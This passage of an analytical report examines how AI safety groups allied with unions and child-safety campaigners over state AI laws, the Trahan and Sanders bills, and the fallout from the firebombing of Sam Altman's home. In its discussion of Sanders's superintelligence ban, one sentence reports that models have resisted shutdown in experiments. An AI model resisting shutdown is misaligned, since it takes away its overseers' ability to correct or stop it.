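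The two groups kept separate brands, which protected their demands but did not settle what the march was about. One safety advocate disliked the general hostility to big technology companies, and a critic could have disliked marching behind PauseAI's placards just as much. But neither group gave up anything it would need later, and both could refuse the next invitation.

### The fight over state laws

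The broadest alliance opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a weaker version with the provision's Senate sponsor, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

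Safety groups wanted to protect state laws on catastrophic risk, unions those on work, and parents' groups those on children. Conservatives such as Bannon distrusted the companies. The organisations behind the People's plan treated the vote as their victory too.

The alliance's victory was short-lived. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House later proposed a national framework that would override many of them. Party was a poor guide to which members of the alliance would hold firm. By April 2026 Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator who had helped Blackburn defeat the ban, was open to negotiating over the framework, Transformer reported. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was still defending the states' right to legislate.

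Some of the same partners also worked together on elections. In Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), the watchdog and 13 child-safety, disability-rights, technology and AI safety organisations urged several Democrats in Congress to reject an endorsement from Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee that supports preemption. The published excerpts mention children, jobs, deepfakes, living costs and immigration enforcement, but not extinction. The AI safety groups evidently thought protecting state laws was worth signing a letter framed around their partners' concerns.

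### Trahan's draft

In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, which offered the safety groups a deal. Leicht describes the draft as a national version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced models, with stronger enforcement and more money for the federal centre that tests such models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

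The most prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which belongs to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the ads linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings without discussing what the draft would do for safety. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht, who liked the draft, blames this on the groups' alliance with unions and child-safety campaigners, most of whom would never trade state laws for narrow rules on advanced models. There is a good deal of evidence for that, since the advertisements made the partners' case rather than the safety advocates' own. But the safety groups also had their own reasons to refuse. California and New York had already passed laws on the most advanced models, and a national law that was weaker than expected could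 have left the groups worse off. They also thought that public anger about AI would get them a better offer if they waited.

Three later proposals offered better terms, at least on paper. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them, including a revised bill from Trahan called the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

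The partners therefore won the point they cared about most. The safety advocates also did reasonably well, because they have long wanted a power to block dangerous models. But Trahan's revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so a company might not know what it had to do until the regulator objected to a particular model.

None of these proposals is law. A group that expects superintelligence within two years may have lost a lot through the delay, even if the next bill is stronger, while a union whose members rely on existing state laws loses much less by waiting. The alliance would be under more strain if, shortly after a serious accident, Congress offered a strong bill on advanced models that also preempted state laws.

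### Sanders's two bills

In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put both camps' concerns into one bill. It included the data-centre ban that environmental groups had asked for, and its condition that AI be "safe and effective" gave safety advocates a reason to support it. Nat Purser, quoted in Transformer, called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". It included broad export controls to discourage companies from building elsewhere, but no plan for a treaty.

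The critics gave up almost nothing. If Congress had passed the bill, construction would have stopped immediately and could not have restarted without laws to share AI's economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Safety advocates would have gotten a delay of uncertain length and a word that the bill did not define.

Sanders's September bill with Greg Casar reverses this. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most powerful systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The bill would also require the United States to pursue international agreements.

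The announcement offers safety advocates almost everything they could have asked for. Its ban is stronger than the Pro-Human declaration's, which could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. But the announcement doesn't address electricity, wages or surveillance. The board advising the agency would be made up of AI experts, so someone like Williams would have no seat unless he was also an AI expert.

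The ban would also need a clearer definition of what it prohibits. It would cover systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. AI already surpasses people at some kinds of mathematics, and models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so a strict regulator might conclude that companies had already built something illegal. A lenient regulator might not find that any system qualified until it was too late.

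Using two bills instead of one may help the alliance. In a single bill, time spent negotiating over data centres can leave less for safety, and vice versa. With separate bills, a union can support the ban on superintelligence in return for help with a bill on workplace surveillance. This works only if each side trusts the other to keep its promise after getting its own bill passed. The partners could reduce the risk of a broken promise by asking sponsors to introduce both bills on the same day, or by refusing to endorse either until both have had a committee hearing.

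Neither of Sanders's bills has become law, so they show what a sympathetic politician will propose but not what he would give up to get 60 votes in the Senate. His proposed ban had no effect on OpenAI's release of a new model, Astra, which Axios noted came on the same day he announced the ban.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After Altman's house was firebombed on 10 April 2026, police arrested a man who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the man had used both groups' online forums.

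PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI said he had joined its chat server two years earlier and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

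Even people who had tried hard to avoid suspicion came under it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. She had expelled Stop AI's founders from her group because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI was in a more difficult position. The previous November, callers had told police that one of its co-founders was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

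Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, blamed their rhetoric, arguing that repeated warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring their concerns could make violence more likely.

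There is little sign that the safety movement's partners left after the attack, which suggests that associating with it was not ruinous. The Tech Oversight Project published its letter with AI safety groups five days later, although the signatories may have agreed to it earlier. Weingarten and other union leaders still came to the assembly in September. PauseAI is still on the declaration's list of supporters, along with the AFT and the actors' union.

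However, these organisations had already joined. If a tenants' group decided in April not to answer PauseAI's email, there would be no record of it. The attack also killed no one, and the suspect had only a slight connection with the groups. An attack by an organiser would be a much harder test. A union that plans to march with either group can ask in advance who vets volunteers and who moderates the forums, and agree on what each partner will say if something goes wrong.

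### Blocking a law and writing one

The alliance against preemption has lasted longer than most joint efforts to write a law, which require every partner to accept the same text. If 12 partners each have an 80% chance of accepting a draft and decide independently, all 12 will accept it only about 7% of the time (0.8^12). Bargaining improves the odds, but each concession to one partner may lose another.

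The American system also favours an alliance that wants to block a bill, because the bill can fail in a committee, in either chamber or at the president's desk. The opponents of preemption may therefore have had an easier job than their 99 votes suggest. But they have to keep winning, because the White House can try again in court or with another bill.

Alliances also break down over funding and elections. Transformer reported that some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realised that OpenAI was funding it. In primary elections in North Carolina and California, safety advocates ended up opposing progressives who gave little weight to the risk of extinction. Voters can choose only one candidate, so the two camps could not keep separate demands the way PauseAI and Pull the Plug had in London.

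The safety advocates have done best when they wrote the text or had a sponsor who shared their fear, as with the declaration and Sanders's September bill. Their partners prevailed in the fight over Trahan's first draft, where the safety groups needed allies with more members. This pattern disadvantages a small critical organisation, which may have neither a role in drafting nor enough members to exert pressure. Its best opportunity may be to join early, while the text can still change, and make its support conditional on one or two clauses that its members can check themselves. The AFT joined the Pro-Human declaration early, and several of the principles on children closely match what it wanted. No organisation of data workers appears among the declaration's best-known supporters, and none of its 33 principles is about the people who label the data.
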